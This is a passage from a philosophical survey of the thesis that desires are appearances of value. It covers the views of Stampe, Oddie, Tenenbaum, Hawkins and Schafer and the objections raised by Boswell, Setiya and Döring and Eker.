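I think the best reply to the bet begins by granting Gregory's verdict that the appearance should count for nothing, because you know it is false. McCormack makes the same judgement about some desires. In McCormack's example, a woman called Ruth wants to drink paint and is baffled by her desire. She knows that paint tastes awful and would make her ill, and she finds nothing desirable in drinking it. On McCormack's view, her desire gives her no reason to drink the paint, not even a small one that her other reasons outweigh. A disbelieved desire therefore seems to be on a par with a disbelieved illusion, as Stampe's view would lead us to expect.

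The first step of his argument should then say that wanting something makes it rational to pursue it *unless you have good reason to distrust the want*. The contrast with the radio man still holds, because the radio man's state gives him no impression of radios that he could trust or distrust.

Gregory could answer that when Mira trusts her craving, she believes that the lemonade would be good, and only this belief makes it rational to drink it. But the bet doesn't show this. The apparent length of a line bears on what to do only for someone who also wants something, such as to win the bet. An appearance of goodness already concerns what is worth pursuing, so it might bear on action more directly. Gregory also points out that decision theory assesses actions by the agent's beliefs and desires, not by appearances. But if Stampe is right, desires *are* appearances, so decision theory already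 takes some appearances into account.

A happier example with Ruth makes the direct connection more plausible. On a long flight her legs ache and she wants to stretch them into the aisle. She judges at once that relief is a reason to stretch, and she stretches. McCormack holds that her desire justifies both the judgement and the action. If she had to defend herself, she might say "I just wanted to", and it would be odd to press her further. On Gregory's view her desire to stretch *is* her belief that she has a reason to stretch, so it can't also be her ground for that belief. He could say that the ache is her ground, which is hard to rule out.

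The example also weakens his point about the film. People usually want to see a film because of what they have heard about it, so citing the want adds nothing to what they heard. But if someone asks Mira why she thinks a cold drink would be nice, "because I'm craving one" is a good answer. Desires may be better evidence about what would bring relief or refreshment than about which films are worth seeing.

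This reply defends the perceptual view against the bet example, but it doesn't show that desires are seemings. Gregory's explanation is simpler where people want what they believe they have reason to do. Stampe's better handles the squash player, who wants to do something he apparently believes he has no reason to do. We can't use the argument from rational action to choose between the two explanations without first settling cases like his.

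McCormack goes further than the reply requires and holds that every desire is either an awareness of value or an illusion of value. Both come from a capacity to tell what is valuable, which works in the first case and misfires in the second. When Ruth is aware of the value of stretching, her desire guarantees that she has a reason to stretch, and in good conditions she can tell this by reflection. McCormack thinks she can know this in good conditions even though an illusion of value can fool her. Similarly, someone may be able to see that an animal is a zebra even if a cleverly painted mule would have fooled her.

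Part of the evidence for the guarantee is that Ruth would be surprised if stretching brought no relief. McCormack contrasts this with seeing a spouse's car in the drive and inferring that the spouse is home, when the spouse drives to work only three days in five. Finding the house empty wouldn't be very surprising in that case. But it would be surprising if the spouse had driven to work every day for ten years, even though the car still wouldn't guarantee that the spouse was home. Ruth's surprise may therefore show only that such desires are usually reliable.

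McCormack's account also allows that Ruth might be aware of a real value and mistakenly believe she is under an illusion. McCormack says Ruth should then discount her desire, even though it still supports the judgement that she has a reason. Suppose, likewise, that a pharmacist confuses Mira with another customer and tells her that her tablets cause sugar cravings. Her craving might be a good response to low blood sugar, but she shouldn't rely on it as long as she reasonably believes the pharmacist.

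## Oddie, 2005: desires as experiences of value

Stampe compared desire with perception to explain why wanting something makes it reasonable to pursue it. Graham Oddie used the same comparison to explain how anyone could know that something is good. His 2005 book *Value, Reality, and Desire* defends realism about value. He holds that some claims about what is good are true, that their truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and that values have effects on us.

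Chappell (2007), in *Value, Reality and Desire*, a review named after the book, finds three linked claims at its centre:

1. Values affect us causally, and this is how we can come to know about them.
2. Nobody can know about value without experiences of value, though having such experiences isn't enough for knowledge.
3. Desires are experiences of value.

Suppose a cold drink would be good for Mira. On Oddie's view, the goodness of the drink can help cause her to want it. Her wanting it is her experience of the drink as good, and she can base her belief that the drink would be good on that experience. If all goes well, she then knows that it would be. The experience isn't enough for knowledge by itself, because last week's tablet could have given her the same craving for a drink that would do nothing for her.

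An opponent will say that heat, thirst and sugar completely explain Mira's craving, so goodness plays no part in causing it. Chappell reports that Oddie answers by adapting an idea of Stephen Yablo's from the philosophy of mind. To illustrate, a red traffic light is always some exact shade, but drivers stop because it is *red*, and they would have stopped for a slightly different shade. Oddie thinks goodness may be related to the physical facts roughly as red is related to its shades. If so, goodness can be a cause even though the physical facts are always present too.

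The comparison helps Oddie only if Mira's desires respond to goodness as drivers respond to red. If she would crave any sweet drink, even a useless one, and feel no desire for a bland drink that would do her a lot of good, then sweetness is a better candidate than goodness for the cause of her desire. So Oddie needs goodness to be able to cause things, and he also needs it to be true that people would want different things if different things were good.

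### Why desires?

In his chapter for Lauria and Deonna's collection, Oddie looks back at two arguments from the book. One starts from the need for evidence about value. Some principles about value are purely formal, such as that if wine is better than beer and beer is better than water, then wine is better than water. Someone who thinks nothing is better than anything else can accept all such principles. To support a claim like "pleasure is better than pain", we need data, and things seeming good to us would supply it. The data can't be more beliefs about value, because those would need support as well. Desires aren't beliefs, and we have them all the time. Oddie still thinks this argument has some force, but he concedes that certain emotions might also supply the data.

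Oddie now thinks the other argument commits a fallacy. In 2005 he wrote that whatever we want has a magnetic appeal and presents itself as needing to be pursued. Since the good simply is what needs to be pursued, he concluded that whatever we want seems good to us. But the morning star appears to be the brightest thing in the morning sky, which is also the brightest thing in the evening sky, and it doesn't follow that the morning star appears to be the brightest thing in the evening sky. Similarly, something could appear to need pursuing without appearing good, even if goodness and needing to be pursued were the same thing.

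Oddie keeps one idea from the failed argument. It isn't mysterious that people can judge something good and not care about it, but it would be very strange if people who were directly aware of a thing's goodness regularly felt no pull towards it. If that awareness is itself a desire, the pull needs no further explanation.

### "It is good, but I have no desire for it"

"Learning to swim is good, but he has no desire to do it" is an ordinary remark. "Learning to swim is good, but I have no desire to do it" sounds as if it needs an explanation. Why does the second sound odder, when both could be true?

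Judgement internalism, the view that anyone who judges something good has at least some desire for it, gives an easy answer. When I call swimming good, I imply that I have some desire to learn it, and then I deny having one. I imply nothing about anyone else's desires. But Chappell points out that this view is unattractive for a realist, because it leads too easily to the idea that calling something good only expresses a favourable attitude, which leaves no fact for the speaker to get right. Stocker's depressed people are also counterexamples, since they judge things good but want none of them.

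Oddie considers a weaker link, what he calls the merit connection, on which calling swimming good implies that I have a *reason* to want to learn it. If I then say I have no desire to learn, I seem not to acknowledge a reason I have just implied I have. Someone else may not have noticed the reason.

Oddie's own explanation is that people characteristically base the belief that something is good on their experience of it as good, and he thinks this experience is a desire. When I call swimming good, my listeners assume that it has appealed to me, and they are puzzled if I say it hasn't. They don't assume that it has appealed to anyone else, because my belief doesn't rest on other people's desires.

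Chappell compares the remark about swimming to "the rose is red, but it doesn't seem red to me", which is only slightly odd and stops being odd once we hear about the strange lighting. The swimming remark should likewise stop being puzzling if the speaker learned from someone else that swimming is good. This seems right, since "The film is good, all the critics say so, but I have no desire to see it" needs no further explanation. Internalists would expect this remark to stay odd, since the speaker still judges the film good. The merit connection also seems to predict that some oddness would remain, since the speaker still has whatever reason the film's merits give her.

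Oddie's explanation is therefore the best of the three, but it gives only modest support to his claim about desire. Someone might call swimming good because she has enjoyed it. We would be puzzled if she didn't want to swim again, even if her evidence that swimming is good was her enjoyment and not her desire.

### Three gaps

If wanting something is experiencing it as good, then a desire is accurate if and only if its object is good. *Thinking Globally, Acting Locally* (Oddie 2014) extends this to preferences, so that preferring tea to coffee is accurate if and only if tea is better. Under the value realism of Oddie's 2005 book, wanting something doesn't make it good.

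Oddie describes realism as the acceptance of three gaps, and something different can go wrong at each of them:

- Appearance and reality can come apart, which makes illusion possible. The tablet makes a warm syrup seem good to Mira when there is nothing good about it.
- Reality and belief can come apart, which makes error possible. Mira believes an advertisement that says a vitamin drink would do her good, and it wouldn't. She may never have wanted one.
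- Appearance and belief can come apart, which makes a person's view of things incoherent. Hitting his opponent seems good to the squash player, who believes that there is nothing good in it.

The squash player must be wrong somewhere, since the blow can't be both good in some way and good in no way. But he can't tell from the clash whether the desire or the belief is wrong. Opponents of realism try to close one or more of the gaps. Hobbes, for example, closes the gap between appearance and reality by using "good" for whatever we want.

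It is less clear how often desires fail to meet Oddie's condition. In 2017 he says that a desired thing appears good in some way, but he also says that to want something, in the most basic sense, is to prefer it to its absence. Suppose the lemonade tastes lovely and will keep Mira awake all night. It is good in some way, so her desire is accurate by the first description. But drinking it may well be worse than not drinking it. In that case her preference is inaccurate, unless "better" only means "better in some way".

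### Wanting opposite things

If accurate preferences match the real order of value, and that order is the same for everyone, any two people with accurate preferences should prefer the same things. Oddie finds this incredible. He imagines Erin, who grew up beside a wetland full of egrets and quits her job at a hedge fund to defend the wetland from a development in which the fund has a controlling share. She then hears about the takahe, a New Zealand bird of which only about two hundred survive. She might do more good by going back to the fund and donating her earnings to save the takahe, but she has no desire to. Oddie thinks it would be absurd to call her preferences defective.

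Oddie answers that value, like a building, can look different from different positions. If two objects are the same size, each will look larger to the person standing nearer to it, and neither person is misperceiving. The setting moon should look larger than the rising sun, although it is far smaller. He argues that desires also depend on point of view, and that some things are closer to us "in value space" than others.

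Suppose your daughter and a stranger are in equally terrible pain and there is one dose of morphine. Oddie thinks it is fitting for you to prefer that your daughter get it, but not to be indifferent to the stranger or to *believe* that your daughter's pain is worse. The stranger's mother is presumably just as justified in wanting her own child to get it. Oddie adds that closeness must sometimes matter even when two things differ in value. If it can break a tie, it would be odd for it to stop counting altogether once one option became very slightly better.

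### How much inaccuracy is left to find?

Perspective affects how valuable a good thing seems, but it doesn't obviously make something worthless seem good, so Oddie can still say that Radiowoman's desire for playing radios is inaccurate. He also sets a limit to partiality. If the takahe's ecosystem were valuable enough, Erin's ties to the wetland could no longer make her preference fitting.

Smaller errors are harder to identify. Suppose a manager wants to give a job to his nephew, although another candidate is slightly better. He might be seeing value as it should look from his position, or he might be biased. With two trees, we could measure the distances and calculate how large each tree should look. Oddie has no comparable way to measure distance in value space, and he admits that the notion is "somewhat metaphorical". He says the people we care about deeply are closer to us. But if caring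 makes them closer, the manager's fondness for his nephew would help to excuse the preference it produces.

Sight also differs from preference in that vision corrects for distance. A friend across the street takes up less of your view than the person beside you, but she doesn't usually look shorter. The mother's preference isn't corrected in this way, even though she believes the two pains are equal. If preferring one outcome represents it as better, and the outcomes are equally good, then her preference is inaccurate by Oddie's own condition. He could say instead that her preference represents the outcome as better from her position. Both mothers' preferences would then be accurate, but they would be weaker evidence about which outcome is better, and the theory was meant to show that preferences provide such evidence.

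Oddie has another solution that doesn't need distance. He suggests that what we want is to have certain properties. Two skiers, Oliver and Orlando, both want to win the same gold medal. They want different outcomes, but both want the property of winning, and both can be right that it is good to have. Similarly, Erin wants to have the property of protecting a place she already knows well, which a stranger to the wetland couldn't have.

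To compare the value of such properties, Oddie uses a theory on which things are valuable in proportion to their richness, which is roughly how much complexity they unify. Playing Bach's *Goldberg Variations* is richer than paying someone else to play them, and he thinks that, for the same reason, Erin's hands-on work is richer than donating money. This would give us a standard for checking preferences that doesn't depend on how much anyone cares. But Oddie says the theory isn't fully developed, and people who reject it still face the problem of the nephew.

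### Iago and Satan

Chappell thinks that we can experience something as good without wanting it, and want something without experiencing it as good. On Chappell's reading, Shakespeare's Iago sees that Othello is good and hates him for it. The line Chappell quotes, "He hath a daily beauty in his life", is about Cassio, but Iago's envy of Cassio would support the argument equally well. Chappell also asks what it would mean to desire a person for his goodness.

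Oddie's later work contains a reply to this. In 2014 and 2017 he says that all desires are appearances of value, but not that all appearances of value are desires. Iago's envy could then involve an appearance of goodness that isn't a desire. But Oddie's explanation of the puzzle about swimming assumed that we normally want what we experience as good. The more experiences of goodness there are like Iago's, the weaker that explanation is.

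Milton's Satan is the opposite case, since he apparently wants what he experiences as bad. (Oddie's book misattributes his line "Evil be thou my Good" to Iago.) Oddie answers that Satan can want what he *believes* to be evil but not what he *experiences* as evil. Describing someone as wanting what they experience as evil, Oddie says, "does teeter on a contradiction". At most, Satan could be torn between wanting what is evil and wanting what is not.

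This answer follows from Oddie's theory, so it won't persuade anyone who takes Satan to be evidence against the theory. Chappell finds the answer awkward and suggests that Oddie make the weaker claim that wanting something is *typically* experiencing it as good. That claim would allow for Satan, but it would also mean that some desires represent nothing as good and so can't be inaccurate. Before asking whether a particular craving was accurate, we would have to find out whether it was one of these.

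### The conditions of 2017

In 2017 Oddie offers a new argument for his view. He sets four conditions, two on our evidence about value and two on the attitudes that are fitting responses to it:

1. The evidence must consist of appearances, which a person can have without believing them.
2. A significant share of these appearances must bring desires with them, since otherwise the pull of apparent goods would be a mystery.
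3. The fitting response to something's value must represent it as having that value.
4. It must be possible to have the fitting response to a good state of affairs when that state doesn't obtain, and without believing that it does.

The condition that fitting responses represent value comes from cases like one where a demon will bring about the worst outcome unless you desire it. If a fitting desire were just one you ought to have, desiring the worst outcome would be fitting, and that outcome would count as good. Oddie avoids this by taking "fitting" to mean "accurate".

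His argument for the last condition uses a world with happy egrets where nobody ever favours or disfavours anything. That state of affairs has some degree of value, so some degree of favour or disfavour should fit it. If we could favour only what is actually the case, anyone who favoured the egret world would be living in it, which is impossible because nobody in it favours anything. If we could favour only what we *believe* to be the case, anyone who favoured the egret world would have to believe that nobody favours anything, which is incoherent. So we must be able to favour something without its being the case and without believing that it is.

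Delight fails this test. Moe mishears an announcement and is delighted to have won Olympic gold. He can't stay delighted about winning once he learns that Joe won, though he can still wish that he had won. Oddie concludes that desire is the simplest attitude that meets all four conditions. A different attitude that always came with desire would be more complicated, and probably rarer.

The condition about bringing desires along favours Oddie's conclusion from the start. If admiration shows us that a gesture is graceful, it can be evidence of value even if it leaves us wanting nothing. Someone who thinks emotions are our main evidence of value could therefore reject the condition. Mulligan would reject the condition that fitting responses represent value, because he thinks an attitude can be correct without representing value. If he is right, desire could be the fitting response to what is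 good without being an appearance of goodness.

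## Tenenbaum, 2007: appearing good as a feature of the attitude

Graham Oddie and Sergio Tenenbaum agree that the things we want appear good to us. Oddie thinks goodness is part of what a desire represents, while Tenenbaum thinks appearing good is part of the wanting itself. In *Appearances of the Good*, Tenenbaum (2007) defends Kant's "old formula of the schools", that we desire everything we conceive to be good and nothing else, which he calls the scholastic view. Kieran Setiya, in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that "good" in the book means something like "to be done".

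On this view, to desire something is for it to appear good from a certain evaluative perspective, such as that of a gourmand, a parent or an envious neighbour. Boswell discusses an example from the book in which Sue throws stones at a boat belonging to Ms. S. Her desire to damage the boat is puzzling until we learn that she is envious. Envy is the perspective from which damaging the boat looks worth doing. It isn't a further goal, since Sue isn't trying to be envious. Her envy also shows in her irritation when people praise the boat.

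Each of us has several perspectives, and a rational person uses what appears good from all of them to form a general conception of the good. For Tenenbaum, an intention is an unconditional judgement that something is good, and it ought to follow the general conception. When it doesn't, the result is weakness of will. Tenenbaum explains how this can happen by adapting an idea from Descartes. You can know that a theorem has a proof without following the proof, in which case your grasp of the theorem is "oblique", or you can work through the proof and see why the theorem must be true. If Mira remembers that her dentist gave her excellent reasons to avoid lemonade, but not what they were, her intention can depart from her considered view. Setiya thinks this improves on Davidson, who left it a mystery how anyone could make such an obvious mistake.

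### Where the goodness goes

Tenenbaum (2007) introduces the view in the chapter *The Basic Framework*, which describes the good as the formal end of practical inquiry, just as truth is the formal end of theoretical inquiry. In *Good and Good For*, Tenenbaum explains that a formal end of action is what an agent necessarily aims at in acting or reasoning about what to do. Someone who wonders what to do this evening is looking for something good to do, just as someone who wonders how far away the moon is wants the true answer.

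A serious rival to the claim that all action aims at the good is that it aims at what is good *for the agent*. Tenenbaum imagines Marshall, who thinks he has a duty to invite his dull grandmother to dinner. He phones to invite her and hopes she will say no. The natural description is that the dinner would be good but not good for Marshall. Tenenbaum thinks plain "good" is the basic notion, and that what is good for someone depends on how certain things persistently appear good to that person. An evening alone still appears good to Marshall after he has decided against it. Whether his desire for that evening is accurate therefore depends on whether the evening is good, and not just on whether it would suit him.

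A belief takes its content to be true, but truth isn't part of that content. Tenenbaum, unlike Oddie, thinks wanting works the same way. Mira's craving is only about drinking the lemonade, and wanting to drink it involves taking this to be good. Boswell rejects the view but describes one of its attractions, which is that when we are moved to bring something about, we aren't usually moved to bring it about *that the thing is good*. For example, Mira is trying to get a drink, not to make drinking good.

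Tenenbaum admits that taking something to be good in this sense may not amount to much. He compares desire to imagining that something is so, which involves conceiving of it, at least implicitly, as true. But if I imagine John Rawls in the doorway and he isn't there, I haven't got anything wrong. So for a desire to be inaccurate when its object is worthless, desiring must involve more than conceiving of the object as good in the way we conceive of what we imagine as true.

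The word "appear" is supposed to supply what is missing. *Appearances of the Good and Appearances of the True* (2009), Philip Clark's comment on the book, reports an example Tenenbaum has used in conversation. Many people can't shake the feeling that predicting a happy event makes it less likely. They don't believe this, but it still seems true to them, though it is false. Desires would be the practical counterpart of such feelings. The squash player who wants to hit his opponent fits this description well. Clark is less sure about Satan, because a devil might have a nagging feeling that his deeds are good, but it would be odd to think that every devil must.

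Oddie's realism of 2005 also gave desires an independent target, since wanting something didn't make it good. Tenenbaum's target is less independent. As Setiya explains, Tenenbaum allows that something's appearing good to you can help to make it good. Some steps in practical reasoning permit a conclusion without requiring it, so two ideally rational people could end up with different and equally correct conceptions of the good. And a desire may present its object as good only if and when it so appears. If Mira fancies lemon and not orange, and lemon appears good to her on just those terms, it is hard to see how her preference could be inaccurate. (A desire of this last kind, as Setiya formulates it, seems to have goodness in its content after all, which is awkward for a view that was meant to keep it out.)

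### Animals and infants

Velleman objected to Davidson that young children want things long before they have the concept of something being worth wanting. The objection also threatens any view that puts goodness into the content of desire. If a dog that wants a bone must represent the bone as good, the dog seems to need a concept that dogs presumably lack.

We don't think that a dog needs the concept of truth to believe that its owner is at the door. Tenenbaum can therefore answer that, if wanting relates to goodness as believing relates to truth, the dog doesn't need the concept of goodness to want a bone. In his book he says that animals and human infants, which he calls "natural agents", conceive things as good although none of their representations has the content that anything is good. He means this to be stronger than the claim that they pursue things *as if* those things were good.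 A sunflower turns towards the light as if light were good, but few people would say that it has a desire.

Setiya agrees that a theory of desire has to cover infants and animals. We mean it literally when we say that they want something, whereas we sometimes say it of machines but mean it metaphorically. But he finds Tenenbaum's answer puzzling, because he doesn't see how anyone can conceive something as good without representing it as good.

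The comparison with belief helps only up to a point. We can tell what the dog believes about the door partly from how it reacts when a stranger walks in. But when it wants the bone, it digs, whines and won't be distracted, and we would expect the same behaviour if it were merely disposed to get the bone. Tenenbaum has shown that his theory *permits* us to say that the dog takes the bone to be good. He still needs to say what would be different if the dog didn't take it to be good.

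### A feeling of fit

Another way to accommodate small children keeps goodness in the content. In *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good*, Hawkins (2008) considers desires that we find ourselves with rather than reason our way into. Her examples are two young badgers from a children's book. Frances likes to make her lunch "come out even", finishing the sandwich, pickle and milk in the same number of bites and sips. The ritual strikes her as a good thing to do, though she couldn't say what is good about it. Her little sister Gloria can hardly speak and may not have the concept of goodness, but she wants many things.

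Hawkins models Gloria's desires on an account of infant perception by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. In the experiments he discusses, psychologists made a solid-looking object appear to pass through another, and infants reacted with surprise. Bermúdez concludes that infants are sensitive to the difference between things that behave like physical objects and things that don't. He denies that they have the *concept* of a physical object, because they can't yet ask whether their expectations are correct. Their experience has a simpler kind of content, which Hawkins calls proto-conceptual.

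She suggests that feelings can have content of this simpler kind too. At some stage a child begins to feel that a certain response fits a certain thing, so that when it sees the juice, drinking makes sense to it. Hawkins calls this an evaluative impression. In her view, desires are the evaluative impressions about things we don't yet have or haven't yet done. If you are already holding a kitten, you can have the impression that holding it makes sense, but we wouldn't normally call that a desire.

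Hawkins counts a feeling of fit as an impression of *goodness* because she relies on an analysis of the adult concept, on which to judge that something is good is to judge that there is a reason for some positive response to it. The child feels the fit that an adult would judge to be there. This also helps her explain how children learn the word "good". When a parent says that the juice is good, the child already feels what the parent means. If the parent then says that the broccoli is good, the child feels no such fit and has to work out what else the parent could be recommending.

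Hawkins thinks these impressions continue after we have learned to make judgements, and can conflict with them. Watson's exhausted mother does not believe it would be good to drown her baby, but for a moment the act strikes her as making sense, while another side of her is horrified. Some philosophers would say that she only wants relief from the crying. Hawkins replies that this could be true of some mothers, but the one in the example is tempted by the act itself.

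The account doesn't cover newborns. Hawkins thinks they have drives and reflexes but no desires, because they can't yet pick out an object to desire.

She admits that her evidence is mostly about what desire feels like and that the theory needs empirical work. The infant experiments don't supply it. An infant's surprise suggests that it expected the object to behave differently. To show that Gloria represents the juice as good, we would need similar evidence that she expected it to be worth drinking. A grimace at sour juice wouldn't be enough, because she may only have expected it to be sweet.

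Even so, if Hawkins's account is coherent, we can credit toddlers with desires without moving goodness from the content to the attitude. Boswell similarly suspects that the states that make actions appear good to us have evaluative content that doesn't require evaluative concepts, though he doubts that these states are desires. Tenenbaum's *In Defense of "Appearances"* (2009) reads the philosopher Christine Tappolet as holding that all desires represent the good in this way, and that they have the same correctness conditions as judgements of value. If Tappolet is right, Gloria's desire for the juice is wrong exactly when the judgement "that juice is good" would be wrong, even though Gloria can't yet make that judgement.

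### Force

Karl Schafer proposed another version of the attitudinal view in 2013, based on the notion of force. An engineer who says that a bridge is safe and a student who starts an exercise with "suppose the bridge is safe" put forward the same thought, but only the engineer gives you a reason to believe it. They differ in force. Seeing something and imagining it differ in a similar way. As Boswell describes the proposal, a desire has its own force, which makes it rational to act or to intend to act, and presenting something as good consists in having this force.

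Tenenbaum points out that Schafer's version, like his own, lets us say that animals and small children have desires without supposing that they can represent anything as good. Tenenbaum's version starts from what desires aim at, while Schafer's starts from what desires make it rational to do.

Boswell doubts that Schafer's version still belongs to the guise of the good. That thesis was meant to explain how our motives make our actions rational, in terms of the actions appearing good to us. If "appears good" only means "makes the action rational", the explanation is circular. The thesis is then just the claim that people who act for reasons have motives that make their actions rational, which nearly everyone accepts.

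Accuracy raises a further difficulty. Commands also have force, and an officer can give one that nobody has any reason to obey. We would call that command foolish or illegitimate, but not inaccurate. If only its force connects a desire to the good, the desire might likewise be defective without being inaccurate.

Boswell classes Stampe, Tenenbaum and Schafer as attitudinal theorists and puts Oddie in the opposite camp. The table compares them on accuracy. Schafer's theory is mainly about rational action, so his entries give what it seems to imply about accuracy.

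| | Where goodness sits | What makes a desire inaccurate | Is the condition the desire's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stampe | In the attitude, on Boswell's reading | The thing would not be good if it came about | Yes, if wanting is enough like perceiving |
| Oddie | In the content | The thing lacks the value it appears to have | Yes |
| Tenenbaum | In the attitude, whose formal end is the good | The thing is not good, though its appearing good sometimes helps to make it so | As a standard, yes; as something the desire represents, disputed |
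| Schafer | In the force of the attitude | The desire favours pursuing something not worth pursuing | Apparently only a standard for what it favours |

### What can a desire support?

Velleman observes that the premises of an inference support its conclusion because of their content, whatever attitude anyone takes to them. The content of Mira's craving, that she drinks the lemonade, doesn't support any conclusion about whether drinking it would be good. If the goodness is all in her attitude, how can the craving support the conclusion that drinking it would be good?

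Tenenbaum could again appeal to belief. Someone who believes that it is raining may conclude that it is *true* that it is raining, although truth wasn't part of what she believed. But this conclusion adds almost nothing to her belief, whereas "It would be good if I drank the lemonade" adds a great deal to "I drink the lemonade", and that addition needs support.

Boswell raises a related problem about how a desire makes an action intelligible to the person who performs it. He starts with the true story of Dave, who was walking down a quiet street one night when it struck him that he should kneel in front of an approaching car. He did, and the car stopped in time. When the driver demanded to know what he was doing, Dave had no idea, and he still didn't understand it twenty-five years later.

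Boswell takes Dave to show that an action can appear to be the thing to do without being intelligible to the person who does it. Dave's case is imperfect evidence, since he also recalled that kneeling had seemed to make perfect sense. Setiya made the same point about Raz's example of drinking coffee for the love of Sophocles. If the coffee drinker baffles you, it doesn't help to hear that she thinks her love of Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee, though it would help a little to hear that she thinks she is honouring him. Boswell concludes that an action is intelligible to us only if we see some *specific* kind of good in it, such as honour, safety or a pleasant taste.

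This causes trouble for an attitudinal theorist, because the presenting-as-good that all desires share isn't specific. Boswell considers two ways to make it so.

One option is to say that different desires present their objects as good in different ways, so that an appetite for a cake presents it as tasty. But tastiness is a property of cakes, not attitudes, so if you take the cake to be tasty, tastiness seems to be part of the content of your state. Boswell defends the general principle that when an attitude presents a thing as having a property the thing itself could have, that property belongs to the attitude's content. The principle doesn't apply to truth, because only representations can be true, and a belief about the weather is about the weather, not about a representation. It does apply to goodness, since drinking a lemonade can be good.

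Boswell supports the principle with an example. His belief that Steve is hairy presents Steve as hairy, but nobody would conclude that there is a special attitude of presenting-as-hairy, whose content is just Steve. The example is convincing about tastiness but less so about goodness in general, because hairiness is one of countless things we can believe about Steve, whereas Tenenbaum thinks that appearing good is common to every desire. But general goodness baffled Dave, so Tenenbaum can't answer Boswell by appealing to it.

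The other way is Tenenbaum's own and uses his evaluative perspectives. Sue wants to damage the boat *enviously*. Boswell replies that Sue may not know she is envious. She may think only that Ms. S is in the wrong and needs humbling, until a friend points out her envy. Her envy helps us understand her, but it can't be what makes the stone-throwing intelligible to her at the time. Tenenbaum might say that only *conscious* perspectives make an action intelligible to the agent. But Boswell says that if Sue becomes conscious of some good in damaging the boat, that good has entered the content of her mind.

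Tenenbaum could accept this last point and say that the content belongs to Sue's surrounding thoughts. On this view, her thought that Ms. S needs taking down a peg makes the stone-throwing intelligible to her, and her desire to damage the boat need not have any value in its content. This position seems possible to me, but it has a serious drawback, since it makes the thoughts and not the desire responsible for the intelligibility. The dilemma also doesn't apply to dogs, because Boswell is concerned with people who act for reasons in a full-blooded sense, which requires an answer to "Why did you do that?" He has not shown that a dog's desire for a bone has goodness in its content.

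### Setiya's review

Tenenbaum's main positive argument rests on the link with intelligibility. He thinks that when we explain someone's action by citing a desire, we show that the action came from a rational, if imperfectly rational, will, and that we can do this only if the action appeared good to the person who did it.

Setiya finds a gap in this argument. Sue's envy makes it intelligible that damaging the boat appears good to her, though Tenenbaum insists that the envy isn't a further good she is pursuing. So this appearance is intelligible without resting on a further appearance of the good, and her action might be intelligible in the same way. Her behaviour might come close to what rationality requires, and make sense for that reason, even if she never represented it as doing so.

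Setiya also objects to Tenenbaum's account of intention. Tenenbaum thinks that intending is *holding* something to be good, and he wants to distinguish this from *believing* that it is good. To do so, he treats "this is good" as equivalent to "I ought to hold this to be good". People can believe they ought to hold something to be good and fail to do it, so the belief and the holding must be different. Setiya points out that the same reasoning would distinguish a belief from itself. We could treat "it is raining" as equivalent to "I ought to believe that it is raining". People can believe they ought to believe something and fail to do it, so believing that it is raining would be different from believing that it is raining.

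Setiya's most important objection, for the question of accuracy, concerns the slogan that belief aims at truth. Philosophers disagree about what the slogan means, but on a modest reading, a belief is defective if what it represents is false. The matching claim about desire would be that a desire is defective, by the standards of practical reason, if its object is bad. Setiya points out that Tenenbaum's opponents, who deny that people see good in everything they want, could still accept this claim.

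### A standard or a representation?

If action aims at the good, as Tenenbaum holds, then someone who acts for bad reasons falls short of an aim that she has simply because she is acting. This differs from a standard applied by outsiders, such as a dentist who disapproves of Mira's craving. But if Mulligan is right that mental states don't in general represent their own correctness conditions, a desire can fall short of such an aim without misrepresenting anything.

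The best argument that desires represent their objects as good is the comparison with belief and perception. When one Müller-Lyer line looks longer than the other, "true" isn't part of how the lines look, but the appearance is still inaccurate. So perhaps Mira's craving can be inaccurate even if goodness isn't part of what she wants.

The comparison fails at an important point, though. When a line wrongly looks longer, the visual appearance is inaccurate because its content, "This line is longer", is false. If "Mira drinks the lemonade" is false, her desire is unsatisfied, which is different from being inaccurate. In perception, the content settles what would have to be the case, and the attitude only presents it as being so. In desire, on Tenenbaum's view, the attitude would have to supply the whole condition that the drink be good. He says it does, because wanting something is conceiving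 it as good. But Setiya couldn't make sense of that notion, and the comparison with belief doesn't explain it.

Tenenbaum's view therefore gives desires a standard of correctness, but without a clearer account of "conceiving as good", it doesn't show that they represent goodness in the strict sense. If Mira craves a lemonade with nothing good about it, her craving is incorrect as a desire, but it may not have misrepresented the lemonade.

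## Rival accounts and objections, 2004 to 2024

Stampe, Oddie and Tenenbaum disagree about where goodness belongs in a desire. Other philosophers think that a desire needn't involve goodness, or that it involves something else, such as a reason. Some of their theories imply that desires can't be inaccurate, while others only change what makes a desire accurate.

### Wanting without valuing

In Lauria and Deonna's collection, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker defend the dispositional view in detail. They start by separating two states that we call desires. Suppose you see some children and suddenly long to be with your nieces. The longing is an occurrent desire, a conscious episode that ends when you start thinking about how long the flight would take. But you probably wanted to be with your nieces before you saw the children, and you will go on wanting it while you sleep. That is a standing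 desire, and Döring and Eker think it consists in a pattern of dispositions. They set three conditions that anyone who wants something must meet:

1. She is disposed to act in ways that she thinks would help to bring it about.
2. She isn't convinced that nothing she could do would help.
3. She doesn't think that it is already the case.

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers look like counterexamples to the first condition. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who care intensely about the local weather but can't do anything, not even call up an image at will. Strawson thinks they can want snow without being disposed to act. Döring and Eker answer that a Watcher who longs for snow would picture snow if she could and thought picturing it would make it fall. She wouldn't do the same for rain. So she has the disposition, though she can never show it. But she knows she can't affect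 the weather, so she fails the second condition, and her longing is a wish rather than a desire.

The other two conditions are a problem for the view that we want whatever seems good to us. It may seem good to you that Mozart should have lived into his late seventies, but you can only wish for that. While Barack Obama was president, you might have thought it good that he was, but you couldn't want it, because it was already so. Döring and Eker also imagine that Pollyanna, the optimist of children's fiction, faces prison for a milk theft she didn't commit. She manages to see this as good, since she will have time to read, but she surely doesn't want to go. Oddie has already conceded that some appearances of value aren't desires.

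Döring and Eker describe a case in which, they say, someone wants something that doesn't seem good to her. Pauline, a devoted filmgoer, wants to see a new French film by a first-time director. The critics disagree about it, other recent French films have let her down, and she will regret going if it is bad. Döring and Eker say that she has no idea whether seeing it would be good, and that it doesn't seem good to her either. At most, it seems to her that it could turn out good or bad.

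This example isn't decisive, because a chance of something good can appeal to us before we know how things will turn out. Lottery tickets appeal to people who expect to lose. Pauline thinks the film might be a masterpiece, so going could seem good to her in that respect.

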